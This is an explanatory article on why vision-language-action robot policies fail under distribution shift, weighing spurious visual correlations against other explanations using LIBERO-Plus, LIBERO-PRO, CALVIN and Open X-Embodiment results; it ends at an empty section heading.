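# Why vision-language-action robot policies fail under distribution shift, and how far spurious visual correlations explain it

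## Robot policies, distribution shift and the competing explanations

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Developers start with a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned to link pictures and words from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. They expect the web knowledge to carry over, so that a robot trained on a few dozen objects can also handle others.

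Many VLA policies almost always succeed in the settings they were trained on but fail when the camera or an object has moved, the instruction asks for a different object, or the arm starts from another pose. This difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. A common explanation for the failures is that the policies rely on spurious correlations, which are links between a cue and the right action that hold in the training data but are not what makes the action right. For example, the cue could be a camera angle that appeared only in recordings of one task. Other proposed explanations are a weak connection between words and objects, a vision system that works poorly from new viewpoints, knowledge lost during robot training, and training data that were too narrow. Which explanation is right matters in practice because each calls for a different fix.

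### How a VLA policy is built

The backbone of a VLA policy is a pretrained vision-language model. Its vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and converts them into a few hundred vectors, called tokens. Its language model then processes these together with the tokens of the instruction. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, explains this design by noting that robot policies and vision-language models take the same inputs, so a developer can start with a vision-language model and add only a way to produce actions.

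There are two common ways to add it. The backbone can output actions as if they were text, with each range of movement assigned its own token. Alternatively, a separate, smaller network called the action expert can read the backbone's internal features and turn them into continuous movements. Action experts usually work by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in a few steps along a learned velocity field until it becomes a short sequence of commands, known as an action chunk. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that starting from noise helps because a scene often allows several good trajectories, and sampling picks one, whereas a network that regresses to a single answer would average them.

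Vision-language-action policies are usually trained by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task, and the recording holds the images, the joint positions, the instruction and the person's command at each moment. Training makes those commands more probable under the policy by maximising the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings, where a is the action chunk, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. The policy can therefore lower its loss by using any image feature that helps predict the person's next command, whether or not that feature was the person's reason for the command.

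Developers usually train vision-language-action policies in two stages, first on data from many robots and tasks, then on a narrower dataset for the target robot. The second stage, called fine-tuning, sometimes uses only a few hundred demonstrations. Most experiments on failure test policies that have been through both stages, so a fault may come from either.

Six models recur in these experiments:

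- OpenVLA has seven billion parameters. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes its training on 970,000 robot demonstrations, with each dimension of movement cut into 256 bins that the backbone outputs as tokens.
- OpenVLA-OFT is the same model with another fine-tuning recipe. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, had it predict a chunk of continuous actions in one pass by plain regression, and average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.
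- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins PaliGemma, a vision-language model of three billion parameters, to an action expert of 300 million. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, pretrained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data.
- π0.5 is its successor. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, wanted a mobile household robot, yet drew 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. They tested it in homes that were absent from the data.
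- SmolVLA is a small model from Hugging Face. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, pretrained it on about 23,000 episodes from 481 datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had shared.
- GR00T N1, from NVIDIA, is meant for humanoid robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a vision-language backbone and a flow-matching action module with 2.2 billion parameters between them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines a later version, GR00T N1.7, beside π0.5.

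### LIBERO and Open X-Embodiment

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study robots that learn tasks one after another, and VLA researchers later adopted it as a general test. It has 130 tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm, grouped into four suites, and each task comes with 50 demonstrations recorded by people steering the arm by hand. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must put one of two identical bowls, distinguishable only by position, on a plate. LIBERO-Object keeps the pick-and-place routine but changes the object. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed but changes what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-100 combines all these variations in 90 short tasks and ten long ones. VLA papers normally report results on the first three suites and the ten long tasks, 40 tasks in all (*DIVA*,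 2026).

LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they saw demonstrated in training, from a fixed set of starting states, with objects close to where they stood in the demonstrations. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that a policy can succeed under these conditions by repeating a memorised motion or relying on where objects usually stand. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) tests this concern with a program that needs no training. It looks up the recorded moments most similar to the current one and combines the actions that followed them. In the original LIBERO paper, Liu and colleagues gave their networks an encoding of either the full task description or just a task number, and the description worked no better. Those networks were much smaller than a VLA policy, but the result suggests that an instruction in LIBERO can serve as a label for a routine that the policy need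 not parse.

LIBERO-Goal is a partial exception because its ten tasks share one arrangement of objects. The opening image therefore does not identify the task, and a policy that ignores the instruction can only select one by chance. In the other suites, the scene can be enough to identify the task.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled real recordings from 60 existing datasets into one training collection, with more than a million trajectories from 34 laboratories and 22 types of robot. By the time of OpenVLA, it had grown to over 70 datasets and two million trajectories. Each laboratory had filmed its own tasks, on its own tables, from its own camera positions, and these differences remained after the files were converted to one format. Camera poses varied widely, and the coordinate frames for actions did not match, so the same action vector could produce very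 different motions on different robots. Such a collection varies greatly overall but little within each dataset, as later measurements confirmed.

### What counts as a shortcut

The worry that an imitator may learn the wrong reason for an action is older than VLA policies. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this problem causal confusion. In their example, a driving policy learns from video in which a dashboard indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, so it predicts the recorded driver's actions very well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking. The policy drives better with the dashboard hidden, even though it has less information. A year later Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped similar cases from across deep learning as shortcut learning, in which a model learns a decision rule that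 scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails elsewhere. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, carry the idea over to robots with a formal definition. They treat an observation x, which here includes the instruction, as the product of two groups of factors. The factors u bear on the right action y: the instruction, for example, and the position of the object. The factors v do not: the camera angle, the background. The right action depends on u alone, so p(y | x) = p(y | u). A shortcut then needs two conditions. In the training data u and v must be dependent,

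p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v),

so that v carries information about the right action. And the trained policy π must make use of it, so that π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u). The first condition concerns the data and the second the policy, and the first can hold without the second.

Why would a policy take up the irrelevant cue when the instruction is right there? *APT* (2026) gives an argument from information theory. Write o for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. What the instruction adds to the prediction of the action, once the images are known, is the conditional mutual information

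I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o),

where H is entropy, the amount of remaining uncertainty. If the images nearly settle which instruction goes with them, H(ℓ | o) is at most some small number ε, and the best policy that looks only at the images has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that also reads the instruction. Take two equally frequent tasks. If background and task are unrelated, and nothing else in the image gives the task away, the uncertainty is one bit. If the background matches the task in 19 recordings out of 20, it is about 0.29 bits, and if the match is perfect it is zero, so the instruction is worth nothing to the training objective. The images also give away more as a task proceeds, since an arm halfway to the bowl is evidence that the task concerns the bowl. Kim and colleagues make a related observation: in a task like scooping an ingredient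 into a bowl, the instruction may matter only at the moment when the robot, spoon in hand, has to pick the ingredient.

The inequality shows that a vision-only policy has only slightly higher loss than one that also uses language. *APT* makes the further claim that training will produce a vision-only policy, noting that the vision-only rule is simpler and that the action expert starts from random weights. This claim does not always hold. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLA policies on identical data and found that they differed widely in how often they followed a false cue.

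### Five explanations

According to the visual-shortcut explanation, the policy infers the task from the scene rather than the instruction. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the component datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another component dataset. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on a real two-armed robot with wrist cameras. They blamed spurious correlations in the images for the robot's poor attention to instructions, and added a module that mixes the instruction into the visual features.

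A second explanation is poor grounding, where grounding means linking the words of an instruction to the right object in the current image and acting on that link. Grounding can fail because the instruction has too little influence on the action. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that a simple linear readout could recover the intended target from a policy's internal features, but that the instruction tokens contributed comparatively little to computing the action. Grounding can also fail when the instruction has a strong influence of the wrong kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, describe policies that respond to an object's name by moving to where that object stood in training, even when it now stands elsewhere. This instruction shortcut fits the formal definition awkwardly, because Xing and colleagues count both the instruction and the object's position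 as relevant factors, and the policy's error is to infer the position from the instruction instead of the image. The policy is still relying on a spurious correlation between a name and a place.

Feature drift can make a policy fail without any misleading cue. When the camera moves, the vision encoder outputs different vectors for the same table, and the later layers, which were trained on the old vectors, process the new ones incorrectly. The policy may identify the right task and object but still reach a few centimetres to the side.

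According to the fourth explanation, robot training damages the backbone. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights to predict commands, and behaviour cloning alone does not reward preserving what the weights encoded before. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) lists systems that guard against this, some by freezing the backbone and others by blocking the action expert's training signal from reaching it. However, *OpenVLA* reports that training the vision encoder was crucial for good performance, perhaps because the pretrained features lacked fine spatial detail, and Gerigk and colleagues note that freezing the backbone does not generally help and can reduce success on the tasks themselves.

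Thin data coverage is the simplest of the five explanations: the policy fails on scenes, layouts and poses of which it saw too few examples. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark of six capabilities, found that spatial reasoning was poor even under training conditions, and suggests that this may be due to the models' reliance on two-dimensional images or the scarcity of varied layouts in their data. Xing and colleagues argue that the quantity of data cannot be the problem, because Open X-Embodiment has over a million episodes, whereas vision-language models generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. The comparison is uneven, because vision-language models are built from vision encoders and language models that were trained on far more data. But the objection does distinguish the amount of data from its structure, and only the structure determines whether u and v are dependent.

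These explanations overlap considerably. A visual shortcut presupposes a gap in coverage, because the training data lacks recordings in which the task and the cue vary independently. An instruction shortcut is also a grounding failure. A policy whose backbone has lost the meaning of "mug" has little except the scene to guide it, so lost knowledge can lead to shortcut behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish three possibilities for grounding after robot training: the ability to find a named object in the image may be gone, present but unused, or used but overridden by a stronger influence.

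### Two tasks and two backgrounds

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes a policy on two tasks, one with a mug and one with a bowl. Both objects are on the table in every recording, the mug on the left and the bowl on the right. The background is a wooden wall in all recordings of the mug task and a white wall in all recordings of the bowl task.

| Instruction | Wooden background | White background |
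|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the mug" | Trained: the arm goes left, to the mug | Crossed: no recordings |
| "Pick up the bowl" | Crossed: no recordings | Trained: the arm goes right, to the bowl |

Here v is the background. Each trained cell holds half of the data and each crossed cell holds none. If task and background were independent, each cell would hold a quarter. A crossed test runs the policy in the two empty cells, pairing each trained task with the other task's background. The training data include both instructions, both objects and both walls, but not in these combinations. For the instruction "pick up the mug" in front of the white wall, the explanations predict the following:

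| Explanation | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Visual shortcut | The arm goes right and picks up the bowl, smoothly |
| Weak grounding, instruction has little influence | The same, because the background is the only guide left |
| Weak grounding, instruction shortcut | The arm goes left and picks up the mug, so the policy passes |
| Feature drift | Little change, because training included the white wall; trouble should come with a third wall or a new camera position |
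| Lost pretrained knowledge | Errors if the policy can no longer connect "mug" with the mug, probably in favour of the bowl; worse errors with objects that only the web data covered |
| Thin data coverage | Failure of no particular form, which recordings from the empty cells would cure and more recordings from the full cells would not |

A fall in success from 95% in the trained cells to 10% in the crossed ones would fit nearly every row. One policy might end 85 of every 100 crossed trials with the bowl in the gripper, while another might stop in mid-air or close on nothing in the same 85. Their success rates would be identical even though their faults have little in common. Gerigk and colleagues therefore also report the shortcut rate, which is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. A trial cannot count as both a success and a shortcut, so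 the remaining trials are failures of some other kind. A policy can even improve without raising its success rate. As Xing and colleagues varied their training data, policies stopped following the false cue before they could complete the right task, and in between the success rate stayed at zero.

A coherent but wrong action is better evidence about why a policy fails than a missed grasp. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) kept familiar LIBERO scenes unchanged and asked OpenVLA-OFT for a different object. In 50 episodes the policy never lifted the new target, and in 94% of them it lifted the old one. It could still see well enough to find and grasp an object, which counts against feature drift and general collapse as explanations. In a related test, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that after choosing the wrong object, the policy followed that object to a new position, so visual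 control of the movement still worked even though the choice of task was wrong.

However, such an action does not identify the cue behind it or show whether the backbone could still have found the right object. In the example, a policy with an instruction shortcut passes the crossed test without locating the mug, but swapping the mug and the bowl exposes the shortcut. When the wall is white and the instruction is to pick up the mug, a policy that chooses a location based on the background goes right both before and after the swap. A policy that chooses a location based on the word "mug" goes left both times. A policy that uses the background to choose the bowl and then tracks it by sight goes right before the swap and left after it. A policy that grounds the instruction correctly goes left before the swap and right after it.

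## What breaks in the LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO stress tests

Because LIBERO's test scenes barely differ from its demonstrations, two research groups released altered versions of the benchmark in 2025. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took the 40 standard tasks and made seven kinds of change, one at a time:

- The third-person camera moves back to as much as twice its distance, swings around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turns on the spot by 2° to 10°. The camera on the robot's wrist keeps its mounting.
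- The arm starts with its joints at different angles.
- Extra objects from a pool of 416 join the scene, or the target object gets a new position and orientation.
- Walls, tables and floors get new textures.
- The light changes in colour, direction or strength, and shadows appear or disappear.
- Blur, fog or glass-like distortion degrades the images.
- A language model rewrites the instruction, for example by calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food".

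Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants, ran existing policies on them and removed those that all or most policies solved. The remaining 10,030 form the benchmark. The table gives some of the policies' success rates, in percent, on all 14,000 variants. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm pose | Noise | Lighting | Layout | Instruction | Background |
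|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

Averaged over the study's ten policies, success rates fall by 62 percentage points when the camera is moved and by 60 when the arm's pose is changed. They fall by 40 points with image noise, 30 each with changes to lighting and layout, 25 with a rewritten instruction and 23 with a new background. This ranking partly reflects how large the designers made each change, since there is no common scale for comparing a 75° camera swing with a new tabletop. Comparing policies under the same change avoids this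 problem and shows large differences. With the camera moved, π0-FAST succeeds about four times as often as π0.

Fei and colleagues also found that policies often carried on with the original task when the instruction was blank or named another object, so the fairly small loss from rewritten instructions is not evidence that the policies understand instructions well.

### New backgrounds and the visual-shortcut explanation

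OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO drops by less than five points when the background changes. The drop would be much larger if the model chose its tasks by the background, like the policy with a visual shortcut in the mug-and-bowl example. OpenVLA-OFT therefore cannot depend much on the texture of walls and tables, either to choose a task or to carry it out.

However, LIBERO offers little opportunity to learn this shortcut. The ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so the background doesn't indicate which task is the right one. This version of OpenVLA-OFT was also a set of separate models, one per suite, so no model could learn from background differences between suites. Unlike a crossed test, which uses a misleading background, a new texture only removes a cue and leaves in place the objects and their arrangement, which can also identify the task.

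The result therefore counts against background texture as the general cause of failure on LIBERO. It doesn't test shortcuts that use the camera view or the arrangement of objects. Some policies are also much more sensitive to new backgrounds. OpenVLA loses 51 points, and WorldVLA, which also learns to predict future images, loses 65. Both lack a wrist camera, but that cannot explain the drops, because OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera loses only three points with new backgrounds.

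### Distractors, displaced targets and blacked-out cameras

The layout column combines two tests that Fei and colleagues also ran separately. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene only slightly reduced the success rates of five policies, including π0 and π0-FAST, but moving the target object reduced success sharply. They take the first result to suggest that the policies attend to the target, and the second to suggest that the policies have memorised its position.

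A memorised target position would explain both why a policy tolerates distractors and why it fails when the target is moved. A policy that heads for a learned position would tolerate extra objects as well as one that tracks the target visually, so the distractor test cannot distinguish them. The displacement test can distinguish them, but imperfectly. Picking up a moved object may require a reach and grasp that the demonstrations don't contain, so a policy could locate the object correctly and still fail to pick it up.

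Fei and colleagues fed the policies black images to test whether they were replaying recorded movements without using vision. With every camera black, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies do need their cameras, although a black image is itself unfamiliar and may disrupt a policy in other ways. With only the third-person camera black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. A close view from the wrist is therefore enough for many LIBERO tasks, even without a view of the whole table.

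The wrist camera also accounts for much of the tolerance to visual change. When the third-person camera is moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 59.7% of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera also helps with changes in lighting and noise, but by less. Fei and colleagues attribute this to its close-range view, which changes less with lighting than the view of the whole scene does. When the arm's pose is changed, the version without the wrist camera does slightly better. A second view does not guarantee tolerance to a moved camera either, since π0 takes images from several cameras and its success rate still falls to 15.8%.

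Outside a benchmark, several conditions usually change at once. Fei and colleagues therefore applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is the covariance between the two changes among successful trials, which simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

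If each change removes a fixed proportion of successes regardless of the other, Δ is zero. In the table, a moved camera leaves OpenVLA-OFT with 61% of its original success rate, and a changed arm pose leaves it with 38%. If Δ were zero for this pair, about 23% of trials with both changes would succeed. A negative Δ means that the true rate is lower, and Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values across their pairs. Scores for single changes therefore overestimate success when the camera, the light and the arm's starting pose all differ from training.

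### LIBERO-PRO and the falls to 0%

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed four things in the same benchmark: the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instruction and the environment. Changes to the instruction included paraphrases, which keep the task the same, and new tasks, which ask for an object or action different from that in the training data. The researchers ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task.

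LIBERO-PRO reports that policies' success rates fall from over 90% to 0%, but only some of its changes cause a drop that large. Success collapsed when objects were moved or the task was changed. Recolouring objects, paraphrasing instructions and changing the environment did less damage, though the amount varied between policies and suites. Even with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

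Success depends heavily on how far an object moves. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5's fell to zero at about 0.4. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with LIBERO-Plus, where π0 still succeeds in 70% of trials with a changed layout. That figure averages trials in which the target moved and trials in which it stayed in place among new objects.

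Zhou and colleagues also describe a trial in which the robot was told to put the salad dressing in the basket, but a can of alphabet soup stood where the dressing usually was. The robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing altogether, the arm still went to its usual place and closed on air. Both movements suggest a memorised location. But behaviour cloning gives a policy no examples of declining a task, so with the target gone, the arm would probably have moved confidently somewhere whatever the policy had learned. Only the direction of the movement is informative. The displacement trials are stronger evidence, because the object was in view and the arm still went towards its old position.

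In another test, the robot could put the bowl on the stove and turn on the stove separately, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Since it could do each task alone, unfamiliar objects or movements cannot explain the failure.

### Scores in late 2026

Policies have improved considerably on LIBERO-Plus since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a robot policy that learns to predict future video along with actions. It reports a score of 87.8% over all changes for this model and 85.7% for π0.5. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate measurement of 84.6% for π0.5.

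The same overall score can mean different things depending on the training data. Fei and colleagues made over 20,000 additional demonstrations by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes, and fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the new training views differed from the test views by only 5° around the scene. The replay method could not supply other starting poses for the arm, because the recorded actions start from the original one, and the policy's score with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new data also contained no displaced targets.

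By contrast, *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy only on standard LIBERO, with no altered scenes. The policy reads up to a minute of past video as well as the current images. It still scored 78.4% overall on LIBERO-Plus, about the same as the retrained OpenVLA-OFT.

The following scores, in percent, are all for the final 10,030 tasks:

| Policy | Camera | Arm pose | Background | Layout | All changes |
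|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 2025 result | 13.8 | 6.0 | 81.4 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| π0, later rerun | 61.0 | 40.8 | 84.1 | 76.4 | 69.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 55.6 | 21.7 | 91.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same, with perturbed data added | 92.8 | 30.3 | 93.9 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| X-VLA | 23.4 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| SimpleMemVLA, standard LIBERO only | 76.9 | 68.4 | 96.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
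| π0.5 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 94.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 58.4 | 87.8 |

Two of these rows need some caution. *ΔWAM* reports its total as successes divided by trials across all perturbations, but its seven separate scores average only about 83% when weighted by the number of tasks of each kind. By that calculation, π0.5 would still be ahead. The ΔWAM model was also fine-tuned on "the official demonstrations", which could mean the standard set or the perturbed one. In the π0 rerun, the policy scores nearly the same on unchanged LIBERO as it did in 2025, but succeeds more than four times as often with a moved camera. Some of the severe failures may therefore be due to a particular fine-tuning run or test set-up, and π0's fall to 15.8% is weak evidence about VLA policies in general.

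Background changes now barely reduce the best systems' success rates, while camera and layout changes remain difficult. Progress on one kind of change does not carry over to another. X-VLA succeeds in nearly 90% of tests with changed arm poses but in under a quarter of those with moved cameras. Tsagkas and colleagues report an even sharper contrast for their own policy, whose success rate drops from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves but falls by less than two points under changes to lighting, background or noise. The simulator supplied outlines of the objects in that experiment, so trouble recognising them is unlikely to explain the drop.

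Models that score well on LIBERO-Plus can still score poorly on other benchmarks. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven changes to tasks for two-armed robots. π0.5 scores only 58.6% overall on this benchmark, and 27.6% when the arm pose is changed. ΔWAM scores 79.3% overall. It reaches 91.3% with new layouts, which were a weakness for it on LIBERO-Plus, but only 19.1% when the camera is moved.

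### Disturbances beyond the camera

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO mostly change what the policy sees or reads. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also disturbs the robot's measurements of its own position (proprioception) and the commands sent to its motors. It has 22 disturbances at three strengths and pairs each disturbed episode with an undisturbed one that has the same task and starting state. Seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed episodes and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. π0.5 scored highest in both conditions, at 97.0% and 62.7%.

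Covering part of the image did the most harm. On average, the policies kept 33% of their undisturbed success, compared with 39% when the reported gripper pose was wrong and 48% when there was a delay between command and movement. At the longest delay, five control steps, no policy kept more than 45%. A visual shortcut cannot explain the losses from pose errors and delays, because the camera images and the instruction were intact when the disturbance began. A policy can lose half its successes because its movements no longer have the effects they had in training.

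Policies differed widely under the same change, so averages over them can mislead. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its undisturbed success, while TBD-VLA, which generates actions in blocks by a diffusion process, kept about 68%. Adding one irrelevant clause to the original instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and a second policy with almost no successes, while the other five kept between about 60% and 73% of their undisturbed success. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds under the other changes of wording. This result complicates the finding that policies ignore the instruction, since a policy that ignored it would not react to extra words. OpenVLA-OFT seems to be sensitive to the form of the instruction without reliably using its meaning. Chen and colleagues ran every policy through a shared interface with the same time limit, so this set-up may have caused some of the failures.

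### What a benchmark score measures

A fall from 97% means less if the 97% never reflected general skill. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility by auditing the benchmarks LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0.

Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately simple 90-million-parameter policy for LIBERO. It has a pretrained image encoder and a small network that outputs actions, but no language encoder and no earlier robot training. It receives a learned code for the task number instead of the instruction. The policy scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Spatial (the best published score was 99.8%), 100% on LIBERO-Object (100%), 98.8% on LIBERO-Goal (99.5%) and 92.4% on the long tasks (98.8%). Jiang and colleagues chose the best of several training checkpoints by their test scores, which the benchmark permits. Without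 that choice, the policy's average falls from 97.6% to 95.1%.

The simple policy's score shows that an instruction in LIBERO only needs to identify the task, as the original experiments with task numbers had already suggested. It does not show that LIBERO can be solved from images alone, because the policy is still given the task's identity. Jiang and colleagues note that a high score is not evidence of broad ability but does not rule it out. On benchmarks with more varied scenes, the simple policy scored far below the best systems, reaching about 60% against 96% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 18.8% against 79.2% on RoboCasa.

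Jiang and colleagues also note that LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO both test policies on inputs from outside the training distribution, so a lower score could mean either that a policy generalises poorly or that it has become too specialised for the original test. To separate these explanations, they looked for changes that stay within the training data.

The CALVIN benchmark asks a simulated arm to complete chains of five instructed tasks, and the score is the average number completed. Policies usually train in three tabletop scenes and are tested in a fourth. In training the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always places them in the same poses. Jiang and colleagues drew new poses from the training range and left everything else unchanged. X-VLA's score fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and the share of chains it finished fell from 70.9% to 45.9%. The scores of two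 older policies also fell, GR-1's from 3.24 to 2.50 and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87.

The training range covered the new block poses just as it covered the official ones, so this was not a failure under distribution shift. The tabletop scene was equally unfamiliar in both tests. If the policies had learned to handle the whole range, their scores should have stayed about the same. Instead, the official score reflected how well they did in one small part of it. Jiang and colleagues call this distribution overfitting, and distinguish it from overfitting to the exact list of test episodes. They checked for the latter by drawing new task sequences from the official generator, which changed the scores by at most 0.11.

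Policies could overfit to the official poses even though those poses received no special weight in training. Researchers compare designs by their test scores and keep what works, so a field can gradually adapt to a test without training on it. Jiang and colleagues support this explanation by noting that the later policies lost more tasks. But the losses are similar as a proportion of the original score, at 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo. That pattern would also appear if the official poses were easier than most. Under either explanation, the benchmark overstates how well the policies handle conditions within their training range.

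SimplerEnv, a simulated version of real robot set-ups, gave a similar result. When the blocks to be stacked started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, even though its training data included stacked blocks. The audit suggests that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so policies may assume that every block is on the table. On LIBERO, by contrast, new starting states from the official generator changed three policies' scores by less than a percentage point. The generator varies the starting states so little that a new sample is no harder than the old one.

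### New combinations and new conditions

The stress tests mix compositional generalisation, where a policy must combine familiar elements in a new way, with domain generalisation, where it must handle new elements such as an unseen wall texture. *LIBERO-Gen*, the benchmark introduced in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, tests the two separately, alongside performance within the training distribution. The best policy, π0.5, scored only 64.0% on the compositional test of spatial arrangements and 21.2% on the compositional test of tasks. Its overall score of about 85% on LIBERO-Plus, where most changes introduce new conditions but keep the task the same, barely reflects this weakness.

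Tsagkas and colleagues found the same kind of weakness on a real robot arm. They trained policies on two objects, each paired with one skill, using 16 demonstrations per pair. In one case the robot learned to rotate a carrot by 90° and to move a banana back by five centimetres. They then swapped the skills in the instruction and awarded points for choosing the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. π0.5, with its backbone frozen, earned 95.8% of the points on the trained pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones. It usually went to the correct object but performed the skill paired with that object in training, such as moving the banana back when instructed to rotate it.

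## How two camera views and two tasks teach a false cue

Xing and colleagues told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went for a Coke can. The spoon task comes from Bridge, a part of Open X-Embodiment recorded on a small WidowX arm, and the Coke-can task comes from RT-1, another part recorded on Google's own robot. The test ran in SimplerEnv, which simulates both set-ups. Bridge and RT-1 differ in robot, table, background and camera position all at once, so the trial can't show which of these the policies used, or whether they favoured the can because it was common in the data. Xing and colleagues therefore measured how the training collection is put together, then built small datasets in which they controlled the false cue.

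### How fragmented the training data are

They analysed 27 component datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a selection that several well-known policies have trained on. From each episode they took the first image, since later frames look much the same, and used two pretrained vision encoders to turn it into a vector of length one. Their diversity score for a component dataset D is

diversity(D) = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − x′‖²)],

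where x and x′ are the vectors of two random episodes from D, E is the average over such pairs, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, a pair at distance 0.1 adds 0.82 to the average and a pair at distance 0.5 adds less than 0.01, so the score is low when a dataset is full of near-duplicates. A dataset of identical images scores 1, the minimum. Disparity uses the same formula with x and x′ drawn from different component datasets, and is high when few images in one dataset have a close match in another.

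The robot datasets had far lower diversity than the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, a recent dataset whose makers set out to vary the scenes, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The disparity result depends on t. The robot datasets are further apart than the image collections when only close matches count, but closer together when loose resemblance also counts. Both results make sense because nearly every image shows an arm over a table, so no two are wildly different, but one laboratory's table rarely looks like another's.

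The datasets also share few instructions. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one component dataset, and only 3.7% of the possible pairs of datasets share any task. Most of the datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The wording is still similar across datasets because so many tasks consist of picking something up and putting it down. The datasets therefore differ much more in their images than in their language.

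The robot's appearance is another possible cue. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the component datasets use a single robot in a fixed environment and that four robot types supply over 85% of the real trajectories. A policy could learn to associate a particular arm with the tasks its laboratory happened to record.

### How much a view reveals about the task

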